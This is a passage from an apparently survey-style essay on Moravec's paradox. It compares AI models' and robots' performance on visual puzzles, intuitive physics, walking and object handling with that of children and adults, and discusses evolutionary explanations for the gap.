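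In one study of exam questions, difficulty for models correlated only weakly with difficulty for students. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, used questions that real students had answered, including 667 from the US medical licensing exam, each tried by more than 300 medical students. They treated 21 models as a class of students and fitted an item-response model to their answers to estimate how hard each question was for the models. The rank correlation between difficulty for the models and for the students was 0.13 on the medical questions, 0.30 on SAT reading and writing, 0.31 on Cambridge English reading tests and 0.39 on SAT mathematics.

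These figures are low in large part because the models solved so many of the questions that little difference remained between easy and hard ones, not because the order of difficulty was reversed. Li and colleagues counted a question as easy for models if over 90% of them solved it. On the medical exam, three quarters of all questions were easy for models, including 70% of the third that students found hardest. On the other three exams, between 22% and 32% of the hardest third were easy for models. Among the third that students found easiest, the share of questions that most models got wrong was at most 1.3% on any exam.

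### Difficulty across kinds of task

Agreement gets worse when a test mixes kinds of task. Behavioural economists use a set of small chores to measure how much effort people put into work, and they also chose these tasks without machines in mind. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested 23 language models on them. The models averaged 100% accuracy on addition, which economists had regarded as demanding, but did poorly at tasks such as counting the zeros in a grid, which people find dull but undemanding. The models also found Sudoku hard. The chores therefore include a clear inversion, but the models' order of difficulty is not simply the human order reversed.

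*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) gives the most detailed comparison across kinds of work. It is a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim or editing a video. Two annotators estimated how long a skilled person would need for each task. Tasks estimated at more than two hours counted as hard for people, and those under half an hour counted as easy. A task counted as hard for AI agents, which are programs that operate a computer by themselves, if five models averaged less than 30% of the available credit.

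Of the tasks that were hard for people, 76.3% were also hard for agents, compared with 57.4% of medium-length tasks and 44.4% of easy ones. So longer tasks were harder for both, as in programming. But only 11.1% of the tasks that were easy for people were also easy for agents. One obstacle was a pop-up window that drifts across the screen. A person closes it without thinking, but an agent that works from occasional screenshots clicks where the window used to be. The 44.4% and 11.1% for easy tasks equal four ninths and one ninth, so that group may contain as few as nine tasks, and its figures are rough.

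How long a task takes a person reveals little about whether it needs quick reactions or a careful look at a picture. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) replaces the single scale with 18, each rating how much of one ability a question demands. A model's results on rated questions are then used to predict its success on new ones, including questions from benchmarks it has not been tested on. The ratings describe the questions, not the people or models answering them, so adding a thousand easy tasks to the list does not change the existing ratings.

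## How models do on seeing and object tasks that young children manage

Other researchers have compared models with younger children than LEVANTE-bench did, some only three years old. They have also taken a method that psychologists use with infants a few months old and adapted it for machines.

### Picture analogies for three-year-olds

In a visual analogy, a child sees an object change, such as a toy doubling in size, and must then pick the picture in which a different object has changed in the same way. *KiVA* (Yiu, Qraitem and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,400 such changes, made from images of household objects and toys. Each involves colour, size, number, rotation or mirror reflection. A trial begins with a question about what kind of change occurred (chance level 25%). Those who answer correctly then say exactly how the object changed (chance level 33%), and everyone finishes by choosing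 the picture (chance level 33%).

Yiu and colleagues gave ten trials each to 42 children aged three to five and divided the full set among 250 adults. They also tested OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4V and two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and MANTIS. On the first question, o1, GPT-4V and MANTIS beat the children at noticing changes in colour or orientation. Their accuracy fell when they had to say how the object had changed, and further when they had to choose the correct picture. The strongest model, o1, trailed the children on number and reflection.

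Even after the researchers told the models the correct rule, the models failed to apply it to new objects when it concerned number, rotation or reflection. Words helped the children more. A further group of 20 children, who went straight to the pictures, did worse than those who had answered the verbal questions first. The samples are small, with only 84 trials by children for each kind of change, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed the practice trial three times.

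In KiVA, o1 did worse than young children on some tasks, but the kinds of change on which it made the most errors tended to be those that children also got wrong most often and adults answered most slowly.

Both OpenAI models are old, and newer models have improved unevenly. In LEVANTE-bench, GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro counted well but were roughly at chance on mental rotation. *Decoupling the components of geometric understanding in Vision Language Models* (2025) found that Google's Gemini was nearly as good as people at comparing shapes when one was turned by 90 degrees, but very poor when the angle was random. The angle made no significant difference to people. KiVA's items for children used only quarter and half turns, so they may have understated the problem. Teaching materials usually show shapes in standard positions, so a model that learned from them would have had few examples of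 other angles.

### BabyVision

In January 2026, Chen, Xie and colleagues published *BabyVision*, a set of 388 picture puzzles that need hardly any language. They started from textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development, and sorted the skills these cover into 22 types. For each type, they picked four or five typical pictures by hand and searched the internet for similar ones, collecting about 4,000 candidates. They removed pictures that contained much text or required cultural knowledge. Annotators wrote a question, an answer and a justification for each remaining picture that could support a puzzle. A puzzle was kept only if two experts independently agreed on the answer and the reasoning. About a third of the puzzles are multiple-choice, and the rest ask for a short written answer.

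The 22 types fall into four groups. Fine discrimination covers tasks such as finding the odd one out or matching a figure to its shadow. In visual tracking, the solver follows a line through a tangle or a maze. Spatial perception includes paper folding and counting stacked blocks when some are hidden. Pattern recognition means working out which figure continues a series.

| Percentage correct | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-VL 235B | Claude Opus 4.5 |
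|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine discrimination | 92.3 | 46.2 | 27.3 | 23.3 | 14.3 |
| Visual tracking | 94.6 | 43.4 | 34.9 | 16.9 | 13.7 |
| Spatial perception | 94.7 | 53.7 | 35.2 | 20.9 | 12.8 |
| Pattern recognition | 97.8 | 53.9 | 54.9 | 29.4 | 17.0 |
| All puzzles | 94.1 | 49.7 | 34.4 | 22.2 | 14.2 |

The adults were 16 people with university degrees. Gemini did best of the models, and Qwen3-VL did best of the open-weight ones. Models show the same weakness outside this collection. *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) gave 45 models picture problems meant for pupils at the end of primary school, with four options each. Even the best solved only some of the problems reliably, and many scored close to chance.

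Chen and colleagues compared models with children on a shortened version of BabyVision, with 20 puzzles that would fit into a 45-minute lesson. Eighty children from one school took the test, 20 each at the ages of 3, 6, 10 and 12. Most of the models scored well below the average three-year-old. Gemini was the only one that consistently scored above the three-year-olds, and it was still about 20 percentage points, or four puzzles, behind the six-year-olds.

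Chen and colleagues write that even three-year-olds solve such tasks "effortlessly", which goes beyond their data. The three-year-olds scored below Gemini, which scored some 20 points below the six-year-olds, so the three-year-olds must have missed at least about a fifth of the short test. No child attempted the other 368 puzzles, and some of those are hard even for adults, who solved only 77.8% of the puzzles about unfolding a cube and 80% of those about finding identical figures.

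Chen and colleagues describe four kinds of failure, each with an example from Gemini. When asked to find the piece that fits a gap in a honeycomb, the model described the outline of each piece in words such as "shoulder" and "neck", lost the fine detail, and chose the wrong piece. In another example, it lost track of a line where several lines crossed. It also failed to imagine a solid structure of blocks seen from the side, because it reasoned about the height of each column and ignored how the blocks hid one another. Finally, it missed an abstract pattern in a row of octagons because it followed the position of the brown segments instead of the change in structure.

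The puzzle with the crossing lines shows a plastic cup, an old newspaper, an apple core and three coloured bins. A winding line leads from each object to a bin, and the task is to match them. A person can trace the cup's line with a finger, going straight on at every crossing, and reach the blue bin. The newspaper's line leads to the yellow bin, and the apple core's leads to the green one.

Gemini's written solution also starts at the cup. It follows the line left, down the outer edge, along the bottom and up into the green bin. It then follows the apple core's line left and down "the second vertical line" into the blue bin. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model changed lines at a crossing and so swapped the bins for the cup and the core. It matched the newspaper to the yellow bin correctly by elimination, but a partly correct answer gets no credit. Random guessing would solve the puzzle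 one time in six, since there are six ways to match three objects to three bins. Gemini solved 13.2% of the line puzzles that ask the solver to connect lines, while adults solved 89.5%. On another type, line observation, Gemini solved 83.3% and most other models scored at or near zero.

Chen and colleagues propose a single cause for all four failures, which they call the *verbalization bottleneck*. They argue that current models translate a picture into language before reasoning about it, and so lose whatever language cannot express, such as the exact curve of an edge. As evidence they offer the model's written solutions and a training experiment. They trained a small model, with 8 billion parameters, on 1,400 similar puzzles. Its overall score on BabyVision rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, but its visual tracking score fell from 10.8% to 9.6%. They suspect that such training mainly teaches a model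 to reason at greater length in words, which does not help it follow a line.

Neither piece of evidence is strong. The drop in tracking performance is small and comes from one small model. A written solution is in words regardless of what happens inside the model, so it cannot show at which stage the model lost track of the line.

### Where the detail goes missing

Scores on BabyVision rose fast during 2026. By June, LLM Stats, a benchmark-tracking website, listed 68.5% for Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NVIDIA lists its successor, Kimi K3, at 85.7%, close to adult level, when the model can run Python code. NVIDIA labels that figure as reported by a partner, and several of BabyVision's authors work at Moonshot. Without any tools, Kimi K3 scored only 55% in tests by Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2026), reported in *ResVision*.

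In a vision-language model, a network called an *image encoder* cuts the picture into small squares and turns each into a list of numbers, a visual token. The language model receives these tokens together with the words of the question. Zhan and colleagues left the models unchanged and altered only the size of the picture. A short program measured the amount of fine detail in each picture and chose a scale to suit. In a fuller version, the model could also pick regions to enlarge, and received each enlarged region along with the whole picture.

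| Percentage correct on BabyVision | Picture as it is | Picture resized | Resized, with zooming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 55 | 74 | 81 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 47 | 71 | 78 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 60 | 68 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 34 | 48 | 59 |

Enlarging the pictures alone closed about half of the gap between Kimi K3 and the adults, and about a quarter of the gap for DeepSeek, even though it adds no information about the scene. The puzzles were already public, so some models may have seen them in training, but that cannot explain why the same model does better with a larger picture. Zhan and colleagues report these results for their own method, and the scores can't be matched to an age because no child took the full set.

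The gain comes from how much each token has to hold. If a token covers p pixels in width and a pattern repeats f times per pixel, the token must hold p × f repeats. Enlarging the picture by a factor s changes this to

ν = pf / s

and multiplies the number of tokens by s². Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a token covers 30 pixels and a stripe recurs every 10. Each token then has to represent three stripes. Enlarging the picture three times leaves one stripe per token, at the price of nine times as many tokens. Larger is not always better, though. When Zhan and colleagues gave every picture the same number of tokens, Kimi K3 averaged 78.7% on five visual benchmarks with about 2,000 tokens per picture and 73.6% with about 5,000.

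Researchers examined the encoder of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next at different stages to find out where detail disappears. They used pairs of finely striped patterns with the dark and light stripes swapped. The two patterns were clearly different after the encoder's first step but almost identical in its final output, so almost all of the difference was lost before the language model received anything.

Counting failed at a later stage, when the language model had to use the image encoder's output. Zhan and colleagues drew strips of 6 to 20 objects across a width of ten tokens and trained a simple classifier to read the number of objects from that output. The classifier got every test strip right, so the output contained the number. Given the same pictures, the language model was right at least 93% of the time with six or eight objects, 27% of the time with ten, and never with twelve or more.

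Only the counting result resembles the verbalization bottleneck, because the information reaches the language model but goes unused. Even in that case, the experiment does not show that putting things into words causes the failure. The encoder loses fine stripes at an earlier stage, and that loss has nothing to do with language.

Encoders can also discard the direction an object faces. In *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025) tested four families of encoder with no language model attached. They made sets of 20,000 picture pairs, in which half the pairs showed the same thing from two angles and half showed it next to its mirror image. For every layer of each encoder, they trained a small classifier to tell the two kinds of pair apart using only that layer's output. The middle layers usually worked best, and in most encoders the information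 faded toward the end. Encoders trained to name what is in a picture did worst. That makes sense, because a chair has the same name whichever way it faces, so this kind of training rewards a network for ignoring the angle.

A vision-language model that gets its visual input from the last layer of such an encoder would not receive the information it needs for mental rotation. That fits the chance-level results in LEVANTE-bench, though Mason and colleagues did not test whether supplying a middle layer would fix the problem. The word "solve" in their title could mislead, because a trained classifier solved the task using the encoder's output. When objects could rotate freely in space, only the largest version of one encoder, DINOv3, gave the classifier usable information.

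A weak encoder is one of three competing explanations for these failures. Another is that the models understand the puzzles but do badly because they must put into words an answer that a person would simply draw. Chen and colleagues tested this on 280 of their puzzles by asking image generators to mark the answer on the picture. The best of them, Nano Banana Pro, got 18.3% right, and none solved a maze, so drawing gave no sign of a hidden ability to solve mazes. These scores are not comparable with those of the models that answered in words, because image generators are different systems.

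The remaining possibility is that models lack knowledge or the ability to reason about what they see. Resizing supplies neither, so this cannot explain the errors that resizing fixes, but it might explain those that remain. With resizing and zooming, Kimi K3 scored 58% at its lowest reasoning effort and 81% at its highest, so solving these puzzles takes more than a legible picture. Earlier tests had found that reasoning adds little. In BabyVision, the version of Qwen3-VL that reasons before answering scored 22.2%, compared with 19.5% for the version that does not. *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026), a benchmark of 1,505 questions about everyday scenes, also found limited benefit from extra reasoning and large gaps between models and people. Extra reasoning may help only once the model can make out the details. Testing one model at every effort level, with and without resizing, would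 check this.

### Impossible events

Baillargeon's experiment with the swinging screen used the *violation-of-expectation* method, which tests infants by measuring how long they look at a scene. An infant first watches a display several times, so that the novelty of the objects or a preference for certain shapes has less effect on later looking times. The experimenter then shows two scenes that are identical except that one is physically impossible. If infants look longer at the impossible scene, psychologists infer that they expected something else. Many take such results as evidence of *core knowledge*, an early-appearing understanding of objects, number, space and agents.

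Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, gave the same kind of test to V-JEPA, a video model from Meta. V-JEPA learns from ordinary videos with parts blanked out. It predicts the numbers that its own encoder would produce for the missing part, rather than redrawing that part, so it can ignore details that nobody could predict. During the test, it watches the start of a film, predicts the encoder's numbers for the next frames and compares them with the numbers it gets when those frames arrive. The researchers call the distance between the two "surprise". The films come in pairs that are identical except for one event. A ball might roll behind a screen in both films but reappear in only one. V-JEPA passes if its surprise is greater for the impossible film, which would happen half the time by chance.

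The largest V-JEPA model was right on 98% of the pairs in the IntPhys test, 66% in GRASP and 62% in InfLevel. Garrido and colleagues then tested a smaller version on one physical principle at a time and compared it with untrained networks.

| Principle | What happens in the impossible film | Test | V-JEPA | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | An object ceases to exist | IntPhys | 85.7% | 51.4% |
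| Object permanence | The same | InfLevel | 72.1% | 52.5% |
| Object permanence | The same | GRASP | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| Support | An object with nothing under it stays up | GRASP | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| Gravity | An object does not fall as it should | GRASP | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| Solidity | One object passes through another | GRASP, InfLevel | No significant gain | |

The comparison is necessary because untrained networks beat chance on some of the GRASP films, which means that those films contain clues unrelated to physics. The scores also overstate every model's performance, because the researchers used the film length that gave each model its best result on each principle.

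V-JEPA learned that objects still exist when out of sight, but it did not reliably learn that they are solid. Baillargeon's display depends on both, since it surprises only a viewer who expects the hidden box to still be there and to stop the screen. Garrido and colleagues suspect that V-JEPA receives too few frames per second to follow precise contact between objects. V-JEPA also showed no significant gain on collisions.

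On a separate part of IntPhys, V-JEPA did as well as or better than human viewers on every principle the test covers. These viewers were adults doing online piecework, so the result doesn't directly compare V-JEPA with infants. Both V-JEPA and the adults did worse when the impossible event happened behind a screen. A harder successor, IntPhys 2, uses more complex artificial scenes.

Even a version of V-JEPA trained on only about a week of video scored above chance. Garrido and colleagues conclude from this that core knowledge does not have to be built in. Their experiment shows that a machine can learn part of that knowledge from video, but not that infants learn it the same way. The opinion paper *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) questions whether video is enough even for machines.

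Garrido and colleagues introduce their work with Moravec's paradox, and the vision-language models in their study fit it. Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, barely beat the untrained networks. But these models produce only text, so the researchers could not measure their surprise in the same way. They instead asked the models which of the two films was impossible, a question no four-month-old could answer. This was a harder test than V-JEPA took, so the low scores may reflect trouble with the question as well as with the physics. The answer format does not explain the maze results.

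## How robots do on walking, grasping and handling

The systems discussed so far only had to look at things. Moravec's one-year-old also moves about and picks things up, and those skills have to be tested on robots. Robots have improved greatly since Shakey and the Cart, but much more at walking than at using their hands, partly because of how engineers train them.

### How a robot learns a movement

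Robots learn most handling skills from human demonstrations. An operator steers the robot through a task of 10 to 30 seconds by remote control, often by moving a second robot that the first one mirrors, and repeats this hundreds of times. Engineers then train a neural network to reproduce the movements from the camera images. Brooks's *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* quotes a description of this method by Holson, whose list of chores Physical Intelligence took on. Holson points out that the operator feels no force at the wrist and can do little more with the robot's fingers than open and close them. He guesses that the results are precise to between one and three centimetres, which is good enough for folding a T-shirt.

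Many developers no longer train robot models from scratch. A *vision-language-action model* is a vision-language model that engineers have trained further on robot recordings to turn images and an instruction into movements. Physical Intelligence's models, such as π0.5, are of this type. Holson explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* that such a model already has some knowledge of teapots and water before anyone trains it to fill a teapot. The company Figure instead trained its newest model, Helix 2.5, first on videos of people's everyday activities, which volunteers and workers record with phones and body-worn cameras, and then on specific chores.

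Robots usually learn to walk in simulation, where they can fall repeatedly without breaking. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries out movements, receives a numerical reward for, say, staying upright and moving forward, and adjusts itself to earn more. Engineers randomly vary the simulated friction, weights and other conditions to prepare the program for real floors. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a body controller that learned entirely this way, in more than 200,000 parallel simulated environments. A second network, which receives camera images and readings from touch sensors in the fingertips, works on top of it.

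### Why walking came before handling

Simulation suits walking because there is little to model. Engineers know the robot's body exactly, it touches the world mainly with the soles of its feet, and floors are rigid. A robot that has practised on many kinds of simulated floor can tolerate a small error in the simulated friction. A program can also detect a fall more easily than a badly folded shirt.

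Humanoid robots have become better at walking at RoboCup, the yearly robot football competition. In AIhub's *Are humanoids the future of embodied AI?* (2026), Joydeep Biswas of the University of Texas at Austin recalls that they used to fall so often that people had to follow them around. In 2026, 55 humanoid teams competed, and the event included an eleven-a-side demonstration match. Biswas credits the improvement to better hardware and to walking controllers that learned in simulation. He says a humanoid that works as a drop-in replacement for a person does "absolutely not" exist yet.

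Walking is not fully solved either. Brooks points out that people are springy and store energy in their tendons, and that a mechanical toy can walk down a gentle slope without a motor. Today's humanoids are stiff and keep their balance with powerful motors, which makes a fall dangerous to anyone nearby. Doubling a robot's height, width and depth multiplies its mass by eight, and Brooks reckons that the energy it needs to recover from a stumble grows at least as much. He advises people to stay three metres away from a full-sized walking robot.

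Handling involves far more contact, with objects the engineers have never measured. Whether a glass slips depends on the friction under each fingertip at that moment, and a robot trained in a simulator that gets this slightly wrong learns a grip that fails. Cloth is even harder to handle. Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* explains that a towel has no fixed shape to memorise and no single correct place to hold it. David Held, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, attributes the difficulty to the many creases that can form, according to Il Post's *Una cosa che i robot proprio non sanno fare*. The article also describes AdaFold, a program that breaks each fold into many small movements so that the robot can correct itself before the cloth is far out of place.

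Touch is the hardest part of handling to give a robot. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. Brooks describes a film from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles, drops matches and takes about four times as long. Newman (2026) notes in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that some companies have packed thousands of sensors into a robot fingertip, but that none of these sensors survive heavy use.

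Brooks argues that speech recognition, image labelling and language models learned from huge amounts of data that engineers had first put into a form suited to human hearing, sight or writing. The engineers could do this because people had long known how to record and play back sounds, pictures and words, but nobody can do the same for touch. He concludes that robots will not learn dexterity from video alone, and he lists Holson's fifteen chores among the things humanoids would need to master.

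Within months, Physical Intelligence's robots had completed 11 of the 15 without any force sensors. Holson had also expected that using a key or spreading peanut butter would require them. He thinks the camera on each robot's wrist, close to the fingers, lets it judge force by sight, from how far the knife bends and the bread gives way. This is the best evidence against Brooks so far, but it doesn't settle the matter, because he had already warned that a robot hand may do one task well and fail at the next. A reader of Brooks's essay objected that a woman born without a sense of touch lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from what factory work demands, and that sight doesn't help a hand searching the inside pocket of a bag.

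### What the success rates say

Newman thinks people should ignore demonstration videos. A video may show the only success in a hundred attempts, in a scene arranged to avoid whatever the robot can't do, and an editor may have cut the pauses. He puts more trust in public contests such as the World Humanoid Robot Games, where he saw impressive feats and many spectacular failures. The list of chores shows how much the setup can matter. Koetsier points out in *The Robot Olympics Will Have Zero Sports. Here’s Why* that the robot in the dog-poop bag test picked up a wooden block.

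Developers have met some of these complaints, mostly without replying to the critics. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) labels a film of a customer's robot "2x speed". The company also admitted that its robots were "often not consistent" at Holson's chores, but did not say how many trials its 52% success rate was based on. When Figure tested Helix 2.5 in 30 rented homes in September 2026, its chief executive, Adcock (2026), posted four hours of footage. This is probably still a selection, because Figure ran 420 trials of chores that take minutes, and four hours would allow only about 34 seconds for each.

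According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), Figure's robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, fold towels or make a bed. It had up to a minute for each toy and three minutes for each towel, and the towel's corners had to meet within an inch. Figure gave no partial credit and counted a trial as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. The company had trained the robot on these chores elsewhere, with other toys, towels and bedding, and made no changes between homes.

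The robot completed 237 of the 420 trials (56%), according to Леви's column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. A version that had not learned from the human videos completed about 8%. With 420 trials, the margin of error from chance on the 56% is about five percentage points either way. The figures are the company's own, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that nobody had independently reviewed them.

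Testing a robot in thirty homes is much harder than what developers attempted before. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) called generalisation, the ability to do even a simple task in a new place or with new objects, the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility. The accompanying paper, also titled *π0.5* (2025), tested the model in three unfamiliar homes on jobs such as putting dishes in a sink. Holson says that Physical Intelligence's robots might still fail with a different table, lighting or sock, and that each step towards generality seems to take about ten times as much data.

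Outside testers found that robots' skills were very uneven. *RoboChallenge* (2025) tested several models on real robots, and the strongest, π0.5, had an average success rate of 43.7%.

| Task | Whole task completed by π0.5 | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Place shoes on a rack | 90% | 90.5 |
| Arrange fruit in a basket | 80% | 82.8 |
| Fold a dishcloth | 20% | 24 |
| Plug in a network cable | 20% | 65 |
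| Arrange paper cups | 0% | 48 |
| Press three buttons | 0% | 0 |

The last column shows why it is worth checking what a robot's score measures. With partial credit, the robot got nearly half the marks for arranging cups without ever finishing the job. Scores from a small number of trials can also mislead. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) tested its robot ten times on each task, which is too few for a precise figure. A robot that succeeds half the time on average will succeed fewer than three or more than seven times out of ten in about one such test in nine.

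New tasks remain much harder than practised ones. In *Embodied Interpretability* (2026), π0.5 had an average success rate of 24% on tasks it had not trained on. Its results on trained tasks ranged from always succeeding at taking meat off a grill to never succeeding at putting a ring on a peg.

Factories avoid much of this difficulty by keeping everything in the same place. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that an earlier Figure robot positioned more than 90,000 metal parts for welding at a BMW plant in 2025. The work took about 1,250 hours, averaging one part every 50 seconds. BMW had put up extra safety barriers.

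### Language models in charge of a robot

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about bodies but have no bodies themselves. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study published by the AI company Anthropic in July 2026, tested whether they could still operate a robot. It compared twelve models from Anthropic and four other companies. The simulated machines included simple devices such as a pendulum, a four-legged robot, a humanoid, and an arm in a kitchen. The study also used a real four-legged robot.

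The researchers also varied how much of the work the model had to do.

| What the model does | Four-legged robot, 12 joints | Humanoid, 29 joints | Arm, 7 joints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses each movement itself | One model kept it balanced but could not stand it up | Never stood it up | Completed 0 to 5.5% of tasks |
| Writes a control program | Balanced it for nearly two seconds | Never stood it up | Not reported |
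| Trains a new policy by reinforcement learning | Stronger models taught it to stand fairly well | Never stood it up | Not reported |
| Steers a ready-made policy | Up to 54 of 100 points on navigation | Not reported | Far better than choosing each movement |

Balancing needs about 83 commands a second, and the models managed fewer than one, so the researchers paused the simulated legged robots while a model worked out its next move. The results in the top row are therefore better than the models would achieve in real time. With the arm, each model had 200 attempts at jobs such as putting a plate on the stove, and the best, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in 11.

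Language models succeeded far more often when they could accept, edit or replace the movements proposed by a ready-made policy, a vision-language-action model. Even so, every language model did worse in charge of the policy than the policy did alone, because it overruled good suggestions. The combination did help on three new tasks that the policy could not do at all. Mythos Preview solved a good share of those, though each model made only 36 attempts.

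No model could steer the real legged robot once around an office corridor, because the models missed openings or registered turns they had not made. One headed for a glass door after mistaking a reflection for the table it was looking for. Simple aids helped more than extra reasoning did. A compass reading improved navigation in every configuration. A pointer that the model could place on the gripper's camera image, to find out which object was there and how far away, raised Mythos Preview's success with the arm from 6% to 32% on ten of the tasks. The newer Claude models did slightly worse when the researchers replaced the camera image with a detailed description, so they must have been using some visual detail that the words left out. That does not fit well with Chen and colleagues' verbalization bottleneck.

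Progress since July has been fast. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks robot control systems by their results on public benchmarks, and by late November two language models ranked above every purpose-built robot model. The better of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, completes one in ten of the hardest tasks on one set of real robots, taking about 30 minutes for each. Playground calculates that the success rate would rise to nine in ten within a year if the pace since September holds, and to about one in four at the slower pace of the previous two years. Playground sells robot evaluations, and its faster projection is based on only three months of progress.

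A benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, also from November, shows the gap between moving and handling more clearly. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that nine language models each directed a simulated humanoid while a separate controller kept it upright. All nine got full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. None got any laundry into a washing machine, and together they racked five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. When they did get a box onto a shelf, the robot squeezed it between its palms without using its fingers.

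### Robots and the milestones of small children

Children start to walk and pick up crumbs at about 12 months. Robots are much further along in walking than in handling objects, and they do backflips before they can walk up stairs, which the CDC expects a two-year-old to do with or without help.

Robots also acquire handling skills in an odd order compared with children. Most children can stack two small objects by 15 months. π0.5 failed every time at arranging paper cups, though that is a stricter task, and *Embodied Interpretability* includes stacking cups among the failures it illustrates. Yet π0.5's successor can use a key and make a peanut butter sandwich, which Brooks counts among the things any eight-year-old can do. The order within household chores looks more like children's. π0.5 was far better with shoes than with a dishcloth, and Lee and Tang's preschoolers were better at tidying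 shoes than at folding clothes. Two chores are limited evidence, but they fit the pattern of closer agreement within one kind of task.

The roboticist Posa (2025) writes in *Physical Learning for Robotics* that robots remain "unable to match even the dexterity of a toddler". This is no longer true of their best single tasks, since a robot can fold a towel with its corners an inch apart and no toddler can. But a developmental milestone describes what a child can do anywhere, with whatever objects are at hand. To meet the milestone of stacking two small objects, a robot would have to stack any two, on any table, without first being given hundreds of demonstrations of stacking. Figure's trials in unfamiliar homes come closer to that standard than most, but they covered only three chores.

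## Proposed explanations of the inversion

Robots walk better than they use their hands, and language models solve equations more reliably than they follow a line through a tangle. Selective examples may exaggerate the general rule, but they can't produce contrasts like these. Proposed explanations include evolution, computing power, our poor ability to describe our own skills, and the supply of training data. Each would explain why the programs of the 1960s could play checkers but could hardly pick up a block. They lead to different predictions about which skills machines should acquire next, so the results of 2025 and 2026 can help test them.

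### Evolution

In *Mind Children*, quoted in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Moravec explains the inversion by the age of the skills. He wrote that the sensory and motor parts of the brain hold "a billion years of experience" of the world, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Natural selection has had far longer to improve perception and movement, so people do both superbly and are hard for a machine to match. People reason rather badly by comparison, so a machine can catch up with them sooner. Moravec concluded that reasoning seems difficult only because we are new to it.

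Moravec (2003) later turned the idea into a forecast in *Robots, After All*. He assumed that the time evolution took to produce an ability roughly indicates how hard it is to engineer. The first animals with nervous systems appeared about 550 million years ago, and brains as capable as a guppy's some 200 million years later. Robots had made similar progress in about 20 years, ten million times faster. At that pace, robots would cover the remaining 350 million years of evolution in about 35 years, matching lizards, then mice, and finally humans around 2038.

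Language models picked up what common sense they have mostly from text, whereas Moravec, in *Robots That Rove*, had called mobile robots the most likely route to common-sense reasoning. These models hold conversations and solve mathematical problems, though no machine has yet matched a mouse at moving around and handling food.

In an essay for the research institute Epoch AI, Erdil argues that age alone can't explain why a skill is hard to copy, because basic communication is also an old skill, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He adds a second condition, that being better at the skill must have brought a large advantage in survival or reproduction. An animal that communicates well gains little if others communicate badly, so selection had little effect on communication until human culture began to develop quickly. Perception and movement meet both conditions,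 but the kind of reasoning that separates people from chimpanzees is too new to meet the first.

Erdil also gives a different account of what evolution passed on. At one byte for each of its 100 trillion connections, the brain would hold 100 terabytes. By his figures the human genome holds about 400 megabytes, which is 250,000 times less. Genes therefore can't contain the settings of an adult brain, but they can specify its general structure and how it learns. Each person has to learn the rest. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, had noticed the same mismatch, which fits poorly with his earlier picture of a brain with a billion years of experience encoded in it.

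Erdil estimates that a brain performs 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second. A person lives through about a billion seconds by the age of 30, so learning everything an adult knows takes 10<sup>23</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Leading AI systems use more computation than that and far more data. He argues that they would already be superhuman if they learned as efficiently as brains, so the brain must have better learning methods, especially for the skills under the most evolutionary pressure. Erdil concedes that if evolution had found the best design early, more time would have made no difference.

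Strong selection also makes people alike, so Erdil thinks skills in which people differ little look easy. He suggests using the gap between typical and excellent performers, after equal training, as a rough sign of how soon machines will master a skill, with a larger gap suggesting earlier mastery. A reader of the essay objected that Olympic gymnasts and professional basketball players are far better than everyone else. Another replied that evolution did not select for these sports, and compared running with chess. The best runners finish a marathon in about 2 hours and an ordinary person can walk it in about 9, or 4.5 times as long, but an ordinary chess player with 4.5 times as much thinking time would still lose to the best. The gap also gives the right order for one pair of robot skills. Few people can do a backflip and nearly everyone can climb stairs, and humanoid robots got good at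 backflips first.

In their version of the evolutionary account, Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people are specialists in whatever survival required. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that a brain can learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. The dispute matters for the meaning of "general intelligence" but has little bearing on the inversion, because the evolutionary account requires only that people be much better in practice at some things than at others.

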